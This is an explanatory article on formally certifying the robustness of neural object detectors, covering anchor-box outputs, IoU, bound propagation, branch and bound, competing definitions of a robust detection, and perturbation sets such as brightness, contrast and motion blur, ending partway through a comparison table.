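# Formal robustness certification for object detectors: what counts as a robust detection

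## What an object detector outputs and what a verifier proves

An object detector finds the objects in an image and marks where each one is. Today's detectors are nearly always neural networks. They take in pixel values and return a set of rectangles, each with a class label such as "runway" or "pedestrian" and a score between 0 and 1. Changes to the image that a person would hardly notice can move a rectangle, alter its label or make it vanish. Robustness certification means trying to prove mathematically that, for a given image, no change of a stated kind and size can do this.

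Much of the verification work on detectors uses images of runways. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, presents a method later named VerifIoU. The paper starts from a system that estimates an aircraft's position during landing from a camera image. Most such systems first run a detector to locate the runway, so an error in placing the rectangle carries over to the position estimate.

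### From pixels to one rectangle

Most of the detectors in this literature that come close to practical use start from anchor boxes. An anchor box is a prior rectangle with a fixed size and position in the image, which the network moves and resizes. The more obvious design, a network with four outputs, one for each edge of the predicted rectangle, performs poorly according to *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026). The two families of anchor-based detector that matter here are SSD, introduced in *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015), and YOLO, whose third version was introduced in *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018).

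Brückner and colleagues trained a small YOLOv3 model on runway images of 128 × 128 pixels. The model divides each image into two grids, one with 64 cells that are 16 pixels wide and one with 16 cells that are 32 pixels wide. Every cell has three anchors, ranging from 13 × 13 pixels on the fine grid to 80 × 59 on the coarse one, so the model has 240 anchors for an image with one runway. The original SSD has 8,732 for an image of 300 × 300 pixels.

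For each anchor the network outputs four offsets and some scores. In YOLOv3 the scores are an "objectness" score, for whether the box contains any object at all, and one score per class. SSD has only class scores, with "background" as an extra class. The offsets then turn into a rectangle by a fixed formula. In Redmon and Farhadi's version, with the four offsets written t₁ to t₄,

centre = (column + σ(t₁), row + σ(t₂)), width = anchor width · e^(t₃), height = anchor height · e^(t₄).

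Column and row give the position of the anchor's cell, counting from zero, and the centre is measured in cells. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the anchor measures 50 × 35 pixels and sits in column 1, row 2 of the coarse grid, and the network outputs the offsets 0, 0, 0.2 and −0.1. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the centre lies 1.5 cells across and 2.5 cells down, at pixel (48, 80). The width is 50 · e^0.2, about 61 pixels, and the height is 35 · e^−0.1, about 32 pixels. The rectangle runs from roughly (17, 64) to (79, 96).

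SSD instead measures the movement of the centre in anchor widths and heights. Redmon and Farhadi's earlier *YOLO9000* (2016) describes the drawback of that scheme. An offset of 1 shifts the box by a whole anchor width, so an anchor in one corner of the image can produce a box in another. The σ in the formula above keeps the centre inside its own cell, and Redmon and Farhadi found that training was less stable without it. The YOLOv3 variant in *IoUCert* allows the centre to move up to half a cell outside. All of these formulas pass the width and height through a nonlinear function, so a verifier loses precision if it has to follow the calculation through that step.

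The detector has now produced 240 boxes. Most have very low scores, but several near the runway may score well and nearly coincide. SSD's training makes this more likely because it treats every anchor that overlaps an object by more than half as a correct match. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It drops all boxes below a minimum score, keeps the best-scoring box that remains, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the next best. Liu and colleagues set the minimum score at 0.01 and the permitted overlap at 0.45, and kept at most 200 boxes per image. For their runway SSD, Brückner and colleagues used 0.15 and 0.5, then took only the highest-scoring box that remained, since each image shows a single runway.

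### Intersection over Union

Both NMS and the judging of results need a measure of how well two rectangles agree. The usual one is Intersection over Union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(b, g) = area(b ∩ g) / (area(b) + area(g) − area(b ∩ g)).

The IoU formula subtracts the shared area because the sum of the two boxes' areas counts it twice. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a predicted box of area 6 and a ground-truth box of area 9 (the annotated rectangle that the detector should predict) share an area of 1, so the IoU is 1 / (6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14, or about 0.07.

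The shared region is a rectangle. Its left edge is the larger of the two left edges, its right edge is the smaller of the two right edges, and likewise for top and bottom. Suppose the true runway box in the example above runs from (20, 66) to (82, 96). The shared region then runs from (20, 66) to (79, 96) and has an area of 59 × 30 = 1,770. The two boxes have areas of 1,984 and 1,860, so together they cover 1,984 + 1,860 − 1,770 = 2,074, and the IoU is 1,770 / 2,074, about 0.85. For comparison, sliding a box sideways by a third of its width reduces its IoU with its old position to exactly one half.

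Brückner and colleagues show a runway image on which a YOLOv3 model's box has an IoU of 0.89 with the ground truth. On a perturbed version of the same image, the IoU is 0.11.

### Testing and verifying

A test changes the image, runs the detector and checks the box. Suppose the test changes brightness by adding the same amount α, anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, to every pixel value. The detector may return good boxes for a thousand values of α and still fail at a value between two of them. If every pixel value may change independently, sampling covers almost none of the possible changes. A 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 pixel values, and testing every combination of just the two extremes of each would take 2^49,152 runs. Other tests search for failures by adjusting the pixels in whatever direction most worsens the detector's output. These often succeed, but *Formal Security Analysis of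 Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) points out that failing to find a failure this way does not guarantee that none exists.

Verification deals with all the altered images at once. Write X for the perturbation set, meaning all the altered versions of one image that are under consideration, N for the network and P for the property that its output should have. The query is then:

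for all x in X, N(x) satisfies P.

In practice, tools search for a counterexample, an x in X for which N(x) violates P. Proving that none exists proves the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard task, in which a tool receives a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The tool answers that the property holds, that it does not hold, or that the result is unknown.

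Verifying a detector takes much longer than testing it. A detector processes thousands of test images in the time a verifier takes to start, and a complete proof about one image can take minutes.

### Bound propagation

A verifier cannot run the network on infinitely many images, so it uses ranges of values instead. In interval bound propagation, the verifier replaces each number in the calculation with an interval that contains every value the number could take, and it computes these intervals layer by layer.

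Wang and colleagues give an example that can be worked by hand. A toy network for an unmanned aircraft has two inputs, the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, the other computes x + y, and the output, a steering angle, is the first neuron's value minus the second's. Each hidden neuron also applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but both sums are always positive here, so it changes neither. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 20.

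The first neuron lies between 2·4 + 3·1 = 11 and 2·6 + 3·5 = 27, and the second between 5 and 11. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22] for the output, which is correct but too wide to prove anything about 20. The output cannot actually reach 22, because the first neuron equals 27 only when x = 6 and y = 5, while the second equals 5 only when x = 4 and y = 1. Interval arithmetic treats the neurons as if they varied independently, and this "dependency problem" gets worse with more layers.

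Linear bounds, the method behind the CROWN family of verifiers, avoid much of this by carrying formulas instead of numbers. In the toy network, (2x + 3y) − (x + y) simplifies to x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16], and this proves the property. The verifier writes a bound on the output as a linear expression in the last hidden layer, substitutes expressions in the layer before, and continues back to the input, where it puts in the ranges. Terms that depend on the same input cancel along the way. A ReLU whose input z can be negative or positive is harder to handle, because its graph has a kink and no single line fits it. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the verifier bounds the graph above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and below by αz, for some slope α between 0 and 1. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) works through the sum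 ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b), with a and b each between −1 and 1. Intervals give an upper bound of 4. With the upper lines, the sum is at most ½(a + b + 2) + ½(a − b + 2) = a + 2, and so at most 3. This is better but still loose, since the true maximum is 2. The bound loosens further as the perturbation set grows, because a wider range for z leaves a larger gap between the two lines.

### Branch and bound

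When the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier can split the input region into smaller ones, on which the bounds are tighter. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes this procedure as a loop. The verifier expresses the property as a number that must not be negative, then computes a lower and an upper bound on that number for one region of inputs at a time. If the lower bound is at least zero, the property holds throughout the region and the verifier is done with it. If the upper bound is below zero, every input in the region is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region and adds the pieces to the list of regions to check. When the list is empty, the property holds everywhere.

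In the steering example, plain interval arithmetic can prove the property once the range of y is split at 3. For y between 1 and 3, the first neuron lies in [11, 21] and the second in [5, 9], so the output lies in [2, 16]. For y between 3 and 5, the output lies in [6, 20]. The output doesn't exceed 20 in either half, so the property holds.

Splitting on inputs works poorly when all of an image's pixels vary separately, because there are too many of them, so verifiers usually split on neurons instead. In the example from Zelazny and colleagues, this gives four cases, depending on whether a + b and a − b are each positive or negative. Both ReLUs are linear within each case, so bounding them loses no precision. If both expressions are positive, the ReLUs sum to 2a, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the sum equals that expression, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, the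 sum is 0. The largest value across the four cases is therefore 2, the true maximum. However, n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases, and a detector has many thousands of neurons, so the verifier needs bounds tight enough to settle most cases early. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs both on graphics processors.

### Sound and complete

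A verifier is sound if its definite answers are always true, so that every proof is valid and every counterexample genuine. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Boetius and colleagues use the words this way, but usage varies. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls a solver sound if its "holds" answers are always true, and counts false alarms as a failure of completeness. Interval arithmetic by itself is sound but incomplete, as the interval [0, 22] showed. Adding branch and bound can make it complete in theory, but in practice a complete verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer.

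Of the two properties, only soundness is essential to a certificate. The competition's scoring reflects this. Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct answer and none for an undecided one, and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

Even a sound method's proofs usually concern exact arithmetic, whereas computers round, and the rounded result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that bound propagation can be unsound in practice even for a plain sum, because the verifier fixes one order of addition and the deployed software may use another. The competition has the same problem with counterexamples very close to the boundary. It reruns each one in a fixed software environment, and if the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points but the counterexample does not count against another tool's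 proof.

### Why detection is harder to specify

For an image classifier, the property P is easy to write down. The output is a fixed-length list of scores in a fixed order, and P holds when the correct class scores higher than every other class. These comparisons are linear, so bound propagation can treat them as one more layer.

A detector's raw output has a fixed length, but the user receives the list of boxes left after non-maximum suppression, and that list can grow, shrink or change order between two nearly identical images. Darkening an image slightly may produce two runway boxes instead of one, or the same box from a different anchor. Checking whether the answer stayed the same therefore requires first deciding which boxes to compare. Detectors can also fail in more ways than classifiers. *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv et al., 2024)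 distinguishes three errors: missing an object, mislabelling it, and reporting an object that is not there. Ruling out the first two does not rule out the third, because a detector can find and correctly label every real object and still draw an extra box on empty grass.

The other difficulty is geometric. A box that moves by one pixel is a different output but equally good for nearly all purposes, so the property has to allow some movement, usually by requiring a minimum IoU with the ground-truth box. But most verification methods are built for linear properties, and IoU involves products and a division. Cohen and colleagues note that it is not convex, concave or piecewise linear. Bound propagation also gives a range for each edge (or offset) instead of a single rectangle. These ranges allow infinitely many rectangles, some of which the detector may never produce on any image in the perturbation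 set.

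## When a detection counts as correct: overlap, class and score

Researchers use "robustness" to mean several different properties of object detectors. Most compare the predicted box with the true one, but two of the properties below have no explicit condition on position. The properties also differ in how they treat labels, scores and extra boxes, so the same detector can count as robust in one paper and fail in another on the same images.

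In the formulas, X is the perturbation set, as before, and x is an image in it. D(x) is the list of boxes the detector returns for x after post-processing, and g is a ground-truth box with its class.

### Which score

A threshold on "the score" is ambiguous for YOLO models because they produce three numbers that could be called the score. *You Only Look Once* (2015), which introduced YOLO, describes all three. Each predicted box has a confidence, which the network is trained to output as zero if there is no object and otherwise as the IoU between the predicted box and the true one. (The objectness score in later versions is similar.) The network also predicts a probability for each class, assuming an object is present. At test time, the detector multiplies the confidence by the class probability to get a class-specific score for the box.

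Suppose a box has a confidence of 0.6 and a probability of 0.7 for "runway". Its class-specific score is the product of the two, 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, the box passes on confidence and on class probability but fails on the class-specific score.

Brückner and colleagues define a correct detection using a threshold on the class score, but they describe their algorithm as applying that threshold to the confidence score. The discrepancy makes no difference for SSD, which has only class scores, but it could for YOLOv3.

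Even when the confidence score estimates IoU, a correct detection still needs a separate condition on IoU, because a perturbation can move the box and leave the network's estimate high.

### One object and one correct box

The IoUCert property is the most demanding of those for images with a single object. For every x in X,

D(x) contains exactly one box b, class(b) = class(g), score(b) ≥ τ_class, and IoU(b, g) ≥ τ_iou.

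"Exactly one" rules out both an empty list and a correct box with an extra one beside it. In practice, the verifier checks only the highest-scoring box. That box can be correct even when ordinary post-processing would return several boxes, which would violate the definition.

Cohen and colleagues use a much simpler property for VerifIoU. Write b¹(x) for the box with the highest objectness on image x. The property is then

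min over x in X of IoU(b¹(x), g) ≥ t,

where t is the overlap threshold. There is no condition on the label or on the number of boxes, and objectness matters only for choosing the top box. If the top box covers the runway but has an objectness of 0.05, the property holds, although a detector that discards everything below 0.15 would return nothing. Cohen and colleagues call this a necessary condition for stability in the property's title, and then define stability by it with "if, and only if". "Necessary" seems the better description, since a user would normally also want the box to survive post-processing.

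The networks that Cohen and colleagues tested cannot show this difference because they always output the four coordinates of one box, with no class or score. Even their detector for handwritten digits locates a digit without identifying it.

Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, are concerned with objects that disappear from the output. In their definition, a detector succeeds on x if

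there is a box b in D(x) with class(b) = class(g) and IoU(b, g) ≥ τ.

Here τ is again the overlap threshold. Extra boxes do not count against the detector under this definition, and the only score threshold is the one inside NMS. They count a detection as failed when the largest IoU among the returned boxes is below τ, with the IoU of any box of the wrong class set to zero. They also set the maximum over an empty list to zero, so a detector that returns nothing has failed. Their guarantee is statistical, but the definition works equally well for a proof about every image in X.

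### Missing, mislabelled and extra boxes

Elboher and colleagues' definitions cover any number of objects. Suppose an image has m true boxes g₁, …, g_m and the detector returns n boxes d₁, …, d_n. They set three conditions, one for each kind of error.

No misdetection: m ≤ n, and for every gᵢ there is a dⱼ with IoU(gᵢ, dⱼ) > τ.

No misclassification: m ≤ n, and for every gᵢ there is a dⱼ with IoU(gᵢ, dⱼ) > τ and the same class as gᵢ.

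No overdetection: n ≤ m, and for every dⱼ there is a gᵢ with IoU(dⱼ, gᵢ) > τ and the same class as dⱼ.

A detector is robust to an error if the corresponding condition holds for every x in X. Elboher and colleagues present the errors as attacks by someone who knows the network's weights and can query it without limit, but a proof of robustness doesn't depend on either assumption.

Every misdetection is also a misclassification in this sense, because if no box overlaps an object enough, no box does so with the right label. The overdetection condition requires each predicted box to correspond to a true one. A detector that returns no boxes satisfies this condition, and a detector can satisfy the no-misdetection condition by covering the image with boxes. If the image contains no objects, the overdetection condition requires an empty list, while the other two conditions hold whatever the detector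 returns.

The comparisons of m and n also catch errors that matching boxes to objects would miss. If the detector draws two well-placed boxes around one pedestrian, each box has a matching object, so only n ≤ m rules out the duplicate. Similarly, m ≤ n rules out the case where a single box overlaps two neighbouring objects and would otherwise count for both.

Elboher and colleagues define these conditions for many objects but verify them only for one true box and one predicted box, because they do not model post-processing. The comparisons of m and n then hold automatically, and the conditions for no misclassification and no overdetection become identical, as each requires sufficient overlap and the right class. However, Elboher and colleagues equate overdetection with misdetection and use the same query for both, with no condition on class. This doesn't match their formula, because a box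 drawn accurately around a stop sign but labelled "yield" passes the query but violates the overdetection condition.

For misclassification they do check the class, using one query to check that the overlap is sufficient on every image and another to check that the class is right on every image. Separate queries are valid for a single box, because both requirements hold together on every image exactly when each holds on every image. With several boxes, both queries could succeed even though no box has both the right position and the right class. For example, one box might surround a pedestrian but have the label "pole", while another surrounds a pole but has the label "pedestrian". A verifier for several boxes therefore has to check position and class together for each box.

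### Properties without an explicit position

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the YOLO benchmark used in the annual verification competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the network in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* as a YOLOv2 model with a much smaller backbone, the part that extracts image features. The network divides a 52 × 52 image into a 13 × 13 grid of cells and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 in total. It outputs 125 numbers per cell, or 25 per box, enough for four offsets, a confidence and 20 class scores.

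The benchmark's property holds if, under every allowed perturbation, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a preset threshold. If "the same object" means the same class c, this becomes

for every x in X there is a raw box b with confidence(b) > threshold and class(b) = c.

"Raw" means the property concerns the network's output before NMS. Kaulen and colleagues do not define "the same object" any further, but Brückner and colleagues write that the queries target specific anchor boxes and class predictions.

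Naming an anchor only loosely restricts the predicted box's position. In YOLOv2, the centre of the box stays inside the anchor's cell, which here is 4 pixels wide, but the width and height can take any positive value. A 4 × 4 box in the middle of a 20 × 20 object could have the right class and a high confidence even though its IoU with the object is 16/400, or 0.04.

The competition's file format may be one reason the YOLO property covers only a few anchors. The format describes a counterexample as a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions that must all hold. In a counterexample to this property, every box considered must fail. A box with 20 class scores can fail in 20 ways, because either its confidence is too low or one of the 19 other classes scores at least as high as the correct class. A query about three boxes therefore needs 20³ = 8,000 alternatives when written out in full.

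Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024), in *ROSAR*, worked on a detector that finds walls in sonar images from underwater vehicles. Their property is about one particular box b. For every x in X,

objectness(b) ≥ threshold, and b's score for the correct class exceeds its score for every other class.

The property allows b to move off the wall as the image changes, provided that its objectness and class hold. It doesn't involve the other boxes either. If the detector finds several boxes in the original image, each gets its own query. Aubard and colleagues did not prove the property for any image, because complete verification required too much computation for their network. They searched for counterexamples and treated the property as satisfied if they found none within two minutes.

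### Which properties imply which

The table below lists what each property requires. "None" means that a box can satisfy the property whatever its value in that column.

| Property | Position | Class | Score | Number of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoUCert (Brückner and colleagues) | IoU ≥ τ_iou | correct | at least τ_class | exactly one |
| VerifIoU (Cohen and colleagues) | IoU ≥ t for the top box | none | used only for ranking | none |
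| Detection success (Liu, Chi and colleagues) | IoU ≥ τ for some box | correct for the same box | only the threshold inside NMS | at least one |
| No misdetection (Elboher and colleagues) | every object overlaps a box | none | none | at least the number of objects |
| No misclassification (Elboher and colleagues) | every object overlaps a box | correct for the same box | none | at least the number of objects |
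| No overdetection (Elboher and colleagues) | every box overlaps an object | correct for the same object | none | at most the number of objects |
| Competition YOLO benchmark (Kaulen and colleagues) | none beyond the choice of anchor | same object | confidence above a threshold | at least one, before NMS |
| ROSAR (Aubard and colleagues) | none | correct for a fixed box | objectness at least a threshold | one fixed box, others ignored |

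For an image with one object and the same thresholds throughout, the IoUCert property implies every other property in the table that has an IoU condition, except possibly when the IoU exactly equals the threshold. Most of these implications are immediate, but the one for VerifIoU depends on how NMS works. NMS never deletes the highest-scoring box, so if only one box remains, it must be that one. This argument assumes that NMS ranks boxes by objectness, as VerifIoU does.

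A detector that satisfies both the no-misclassification and no-overdetection conditions returns exactly one box, with the right class and enough overlap. This is the IoUCert property without its score threshold. The no-misclassification condition alone is equivalent to the definition used by Liu, Chi and colleagues, since both require one such box and allow extra ones.

Neither VerifIoU's property nor the definition of Liu, Chi and colleagues implies the other. Suppose the detector returns a box on a taxiway with a score of 0.9 and a box on the runway with a score of 0.6, both labelled "runway". The runway box satisfies the definition of Liu, Chi and colleagues, but VerifIoU's property fails because it applies only to the highest-scoring box, which is on the taxiway. If instead the highest-scoring box is in the right place but has the wrong label, VerifIoU's property holds and the definition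 of Liu, Chi and colleagues is not met.

The ROSAR property implies the competition's property if the query covers the fixed box and both properties use the same score. Neither implies any of the IoU conditions. A detector can also satisfy the IoUCert property and still fail the ROSAR one, because the two properties put "every" and "some" in a different order.

### Some box on every image, or one box on all of them

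Compare two statements, in which a "box" means the output of one particular anchor:

for every x in X, there is a box b that is correct on x;

there is a box b such that, for every x in X, b is correct on x.

The claim that one fixed box is correct on all the images is stronger than the claim that each image has a correct box. The second can hold without the first, because the correct box may differ from image to image.

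Suppose a runway lies on the border between two grid cells, and the perturbation is again a brightness change α between −0.1 and 0.1. An anchor in the left cell and an anchor in the right cell each produce a good box, with an IoU of 0.9 throughout, and the two boxes nearly coincide. The left box has a score of 0.5 − 3α, the right box has a score of 0.5 + 3α, and the score threshold is 0.5. Only the left box passes on a darker image, and only the right box passes on a brighter one. Both pass on the original image, where NMS removes the duplicate. The user therefore always receives exactly one good box, but neither box is correct on every image. The IoUCert property holds here, and the ROSAR property fails for both boxes.

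A user would rarely care which anchor produced the box, so the weaker statement is usually the one that matters. The stronger statement is easier to check because a verifier can treat each box separately, whereas the weaker one requires it to track how the boxes vary together. Interval arithmetic gives both scores the range [0.2, 0.8], so it can't rule out that both are 0.2 on the same image. Linear bounds can do better because the two scores always add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Splitting the range of α at zero also works, because the left box is correct throughout the darker half and the right box throughout the brighter half, so one fixed box is enough for each half.

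Liu, Chi and colleagues establish the weaker statement by way of the stronger one. They compute a region that, with high probability, contains the network's output, and look for a single box that has the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap at every point of this region. NMS could still delete this box in favour of a better-scoring one, so they also require any box of the same class that could displace it to overlap the ground truth sufficiently. If a box meets these conditions, every output in the region leads to at least one correct detection after NMS. In the runway example, with a minimum confidence of 0.5, neither box would qualify, even though the weaker statement is true.

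The competition's wording, "at least one" box under "any" perturbation, could mean that each image has some correct box or that one fixed box is correct on every image. Only the first reading fits the file format, because Kaulen and colleagues state that tools interpret each specification as the definition of a counterexample, and a counterexample is one image. A single image on which every box fails refutes the first claim, but refuting the second may take a different image for each box. In the runway example, the left box fails only on brighter images and the right box only on darker ones. A query that covers several boxes therefore tests the first, weaker claim, and a user who wants the stronger one has to run a separate query for each box.

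### The ground truth or the clean prediction

Robustness can also mean that the detector's answer stays the same, whether or not it was originally correct. Liu, Chi and colleagues introduce verification this way, as a check that some feature of the output is the same for the perturbed image as for the original. But their definition for detection compares boxes with the ground truth, as do the definitions of Brückner, Cohen, Elboher and their colleagues. Aubard and colleagues instead compare boxes with those the detector predicts on the unperturbed, or "clean", image.

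The choice matters most when the clean prediction is wrong. Suppose the sonar detector reports a wall on empty seabed. ROSAR then tests whether this false wall persists under noise, and if it does, the detector counts as robust. If the detector misses a real wall in the clean image, there is no box to test, so ROSAR does not check for the omission. A property based on the ground truth that also forbids extra boxes fails in both cases, because the clean image itself normally belongs to the perturbation set. For this reason, Brückner and colleagues evaluate their method only on images where the detector is correct. The fraction of these images that a verifier proves robust therefore does not measure how often the detector is reliable across all images.

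An annotator has to supply the ground truth, so it is available for a test set but not for a new image during a flight. It also has to remain valid under the perturbation. Cohen and colleagues assume that their perturbations do not move the true box, which is reasonable for brightness changes but would not be for a rotation.

The prediction on a perturbed image can match a correct clean prediction at a given IoU threshold without matching the ground truth at that threshold. For example, suppose three boxes have the same top and bottom edges. The true box runs horizontally from 0 to 12, the clean prediction from 4 to 16, and the perturbed prediction from 8 to 20. The clean prediction has an IoU of 8/16 = 0.5 with each of the other two boxes, but the perturbed prediction and the true box share only 4 units out of 20, so their IoU is 0.2.

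There is a way to convert between the two. The quantity 1 − IoU behaves like a distance, in that going from one box to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Writing p for the clean prediction and b for the perturbed one, this gives

IoU(b, g) ≥ IoU(b, p) + IoU(p, g) − 1.

If the clean prediction has an IoU of 0.89 with the ground truth, and a verifier proves that every perturbed prediction has an IoU of at least 0.9 with the clean one, then every perturbed prediction has an IoU of at least 0.79 with the ground truth. If both values are only 0.5, the inequality gives a lower bound of 0, so it doesn't guarantee any overlap with the ground truth.

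### Two objects that overlap

Most of the definitions become less reliable when an image contains several objects. Suppose two pedestrians stand close together, with true boxes g₁ = [0, 0, 10, 10] and g₂ = [2, 0, 12, 10], where the numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges. The detector returns two boxes, both labelled "pedestrian": d₁ = [1, 0, 11, 10], which lies between the true boxes, and d₂, which is far away on empty pavement. The box d₁ shares an area of 90 with each true box, so its IoU with each is 90 / (100 + 100 − 90), or about 0.82.

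One pedestrian has no box of their own, but the no-misdetection condition holds because there are two objects and two predicted boxes, and each object overlaps some predicted box by more than 0.5. The no-misclassification condition also holds. The detector passes these two checks only because it made an additional mistake, the stray box. Without that box, there would be fewer boxes than objects and both conditions would fail. The success condition of Liu, Chi and colleagues, applied to each pedestrian in turn, holds with or without the stray box because it doesn't compare the number of boxes with the number of objects.

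Brückner and colleagues also give a definition for several objects, although they verify only the single-object case. The definition requires as many predicted boxes as true ones and, for each true box, a prediction with the correct class and a high enough score and overlap. This output also passes if its scores are high enough.

The no-overdetection condition catches the error, since the stray box overlaps neither pedestrian. For two objects, checking the no-misclassification and no-overdetection conditions together is enough. If both pedestrians can be matched only with d₁, then d₂ matches neither and the no-overdetection condition fails. If d₂ matches one of them, d₁ can be matched with the other.

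This argument fails with three objects. For example, a third pedestrian could be at g₃ = [30, 0, 40, 10], with the boxes d₂ = [27, 0, 37, 10] and d₃ = [33, 0, 43, 10] replacing the stray box. Both boxes have an IoU of 70/130, about 0.54, with g₃. Their IoU with each other is 40/160 = 0.25, so NMS with a permitted overlap of 0.5 keeps both. There are now three objects and three boxes, every object overlaps a box, and every box overlaps an object. All three of Elboher and colleagues' conditions therefore hold at a threshold of 0.5, even though the first two pedestrians share one box and the third has two.

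A definition excludes this only if it requires each true box to be paired with its own predicted box, with the right class and enough overlap, and no predicted box to be left unpaired. None of the definitions above requires such a pairing.

With a pairing requirement, NMS could also make a detector fail when true boxes overlap heavily. The true boxes g₁ and g₂ share an area of 80 and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. If the network placed a box perfectly on each of the first two pedestrians, NMS with a permitted overlap of 0.5 would delete one as a duplicate, and the detector would fail despite the network's correct output.

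## Which changes to the image are allowed

Every property in the previous section must hold for every image x in a set X, so the value of a proof depends on which images X contains. Researchers who verify detectors have mostly used four kinds of change: independent noise on every pixel, a shift in brightness, a change in contrast, and motion blur.

### Four perturbation sets

Let x₀ be the original image, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (full intensity), and let ε be the size of the perturbation. The sets are then:

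Noise: X = {x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i}

Brightness: X = {x₀ + α : −ε ≤ α ≤ ε}

Contrast: X = {(1 + α) · x₀ : −ε ≤ α ≤ ε}

Motion blur: X = {(1 − z) · x₀ + z · blur(x₀) : 0 ≤ z ≤ ε}

In the noise set, each pixel value varies separately, so a 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 free parameters. Each of the other three sets has one free parameter, either α or z. A small ε excludes adversarial patches, such as stickers, because they change a few pixels by a large amount.

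The contrast formula multiplies every value by the same factor. With α = −0.5, two neighbouring pixels at 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.4 and 0.2, so the difference between them halves, but the image also gets darker. Some image software instead scales values around their average, which keeps the overall brightness the same.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours, using a grid of weights called the kernel. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) models camera shake with a kernel whose weights lie along one line. Its 3 × 3 kernel for a 45° shake has three weights of 1/3 on a diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For IoUCert, Brückner and colleagues use kernels of size 5 at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Each query fixes the size and angle, so only the blur strength z varies. If a runway marking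 is one pixel wide, with a value of 0.9 on a background of 0.4, full blur across it with a size-5 kernel lowers its value to 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.5, while blur along it changes almost nothing.

Values of z between 0 and 1 mix the sharp image with the fully blurred one. A shorter camera shake is different because it would need a smaller kernel, so a proof for kernel size 5 does not cover size 3.

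For the same ε, the noise set contains the brightness, contrast and blur sets. A brightness shift changes each pixel by at most ε, and so does a contrast change, because pixel values are at most 1. Blur changes a pixel by z times the difference between two values in the 0–1 range, which is also at most ε. A proof for noise therefore also holds for the other three sets, but a counterexample for noise usually lies outside them. Consistent with this, *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) reports a classifier that is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast changes.

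### Encoding the change as a layer

All three one-parameter sets consist of images of the form x₀ + z · r, where r is a fixed image and z is a number (α for brightness and contrast). The image r is 1 everywhere for brightness, x₀ for contrast, and blur(x₀) − x₀ for blur. A verifier can compute r in advance and add a linear layer in front of the network that takes z and outputs the altered image. An ordinary verifier can handle the combined network, which has a single input.

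Representing a brightness shift as a single variable z, added to every pixel, helps because the verifier no longer has to treat pixels as independent. Suppose a neuron in the first layer subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, as an edge filter does, and ε is 0.1. If noise can change each pixel separately by up to ε, the difference can change by up to 0.2. A brightness shift leaves the difference unchanged, and linear bounds capture this because z cancels. Splitting on the input also becomes practical, because dividing the range of z into 100 pieces gives only 100 easier problems.

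Brückner and Lomuscio compared their layer with an older method that gives each pixel its own range, from the lowest to the highest value in its neighbourhood. They tested both on 50 images, using an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. With the layer, they proved 40 images robust to the full 3 × 3 blur at 45°. With the older method they proved none, and the verifier found counterexamples for all 50. The older method lets one pixel copy its left neighbour while the next copies its right, so these counterexamples need not be blurred photographs. When the older method does succeed, it has the advantage that one proof covers every blur kernel of that size.

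The added layer can also be a whole neural network. *veriFIRE* (2026) concerns a wildfire detection system whose sensor manufacturer supplies a blur model that verifiers cannot process directly. A second neural network, trained to imitate this model, therefore generates the blur from four parameters: two spatial offsets, a blur width and an intensity. The proof covers the imitation, and applying it to the real sensor relies on the imitation error being negligible next to sensor noise, as *veriFIRE* argues.

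Separate proofs of robustness to two changes do not cover both changes at once. A detector might tolerate a blurred image or a dark one, yet fail on an image that is both dark and blurred. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* addresses blur-like distortions combined with independent pixel noise.

### What a given ε means

The ranges researchers test vary widely. The table below includes *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023), which covers a related task where a network locates 16 points on a runway.

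| Work | Noise | Brightness | Contrast | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, digits | up to 0.002 | up to 0.002 | up to 0.2 | not tested |
| Cohen and colleagues, runways | up to 0.002 | up to 0.02 | up to 0.1 | not tested |
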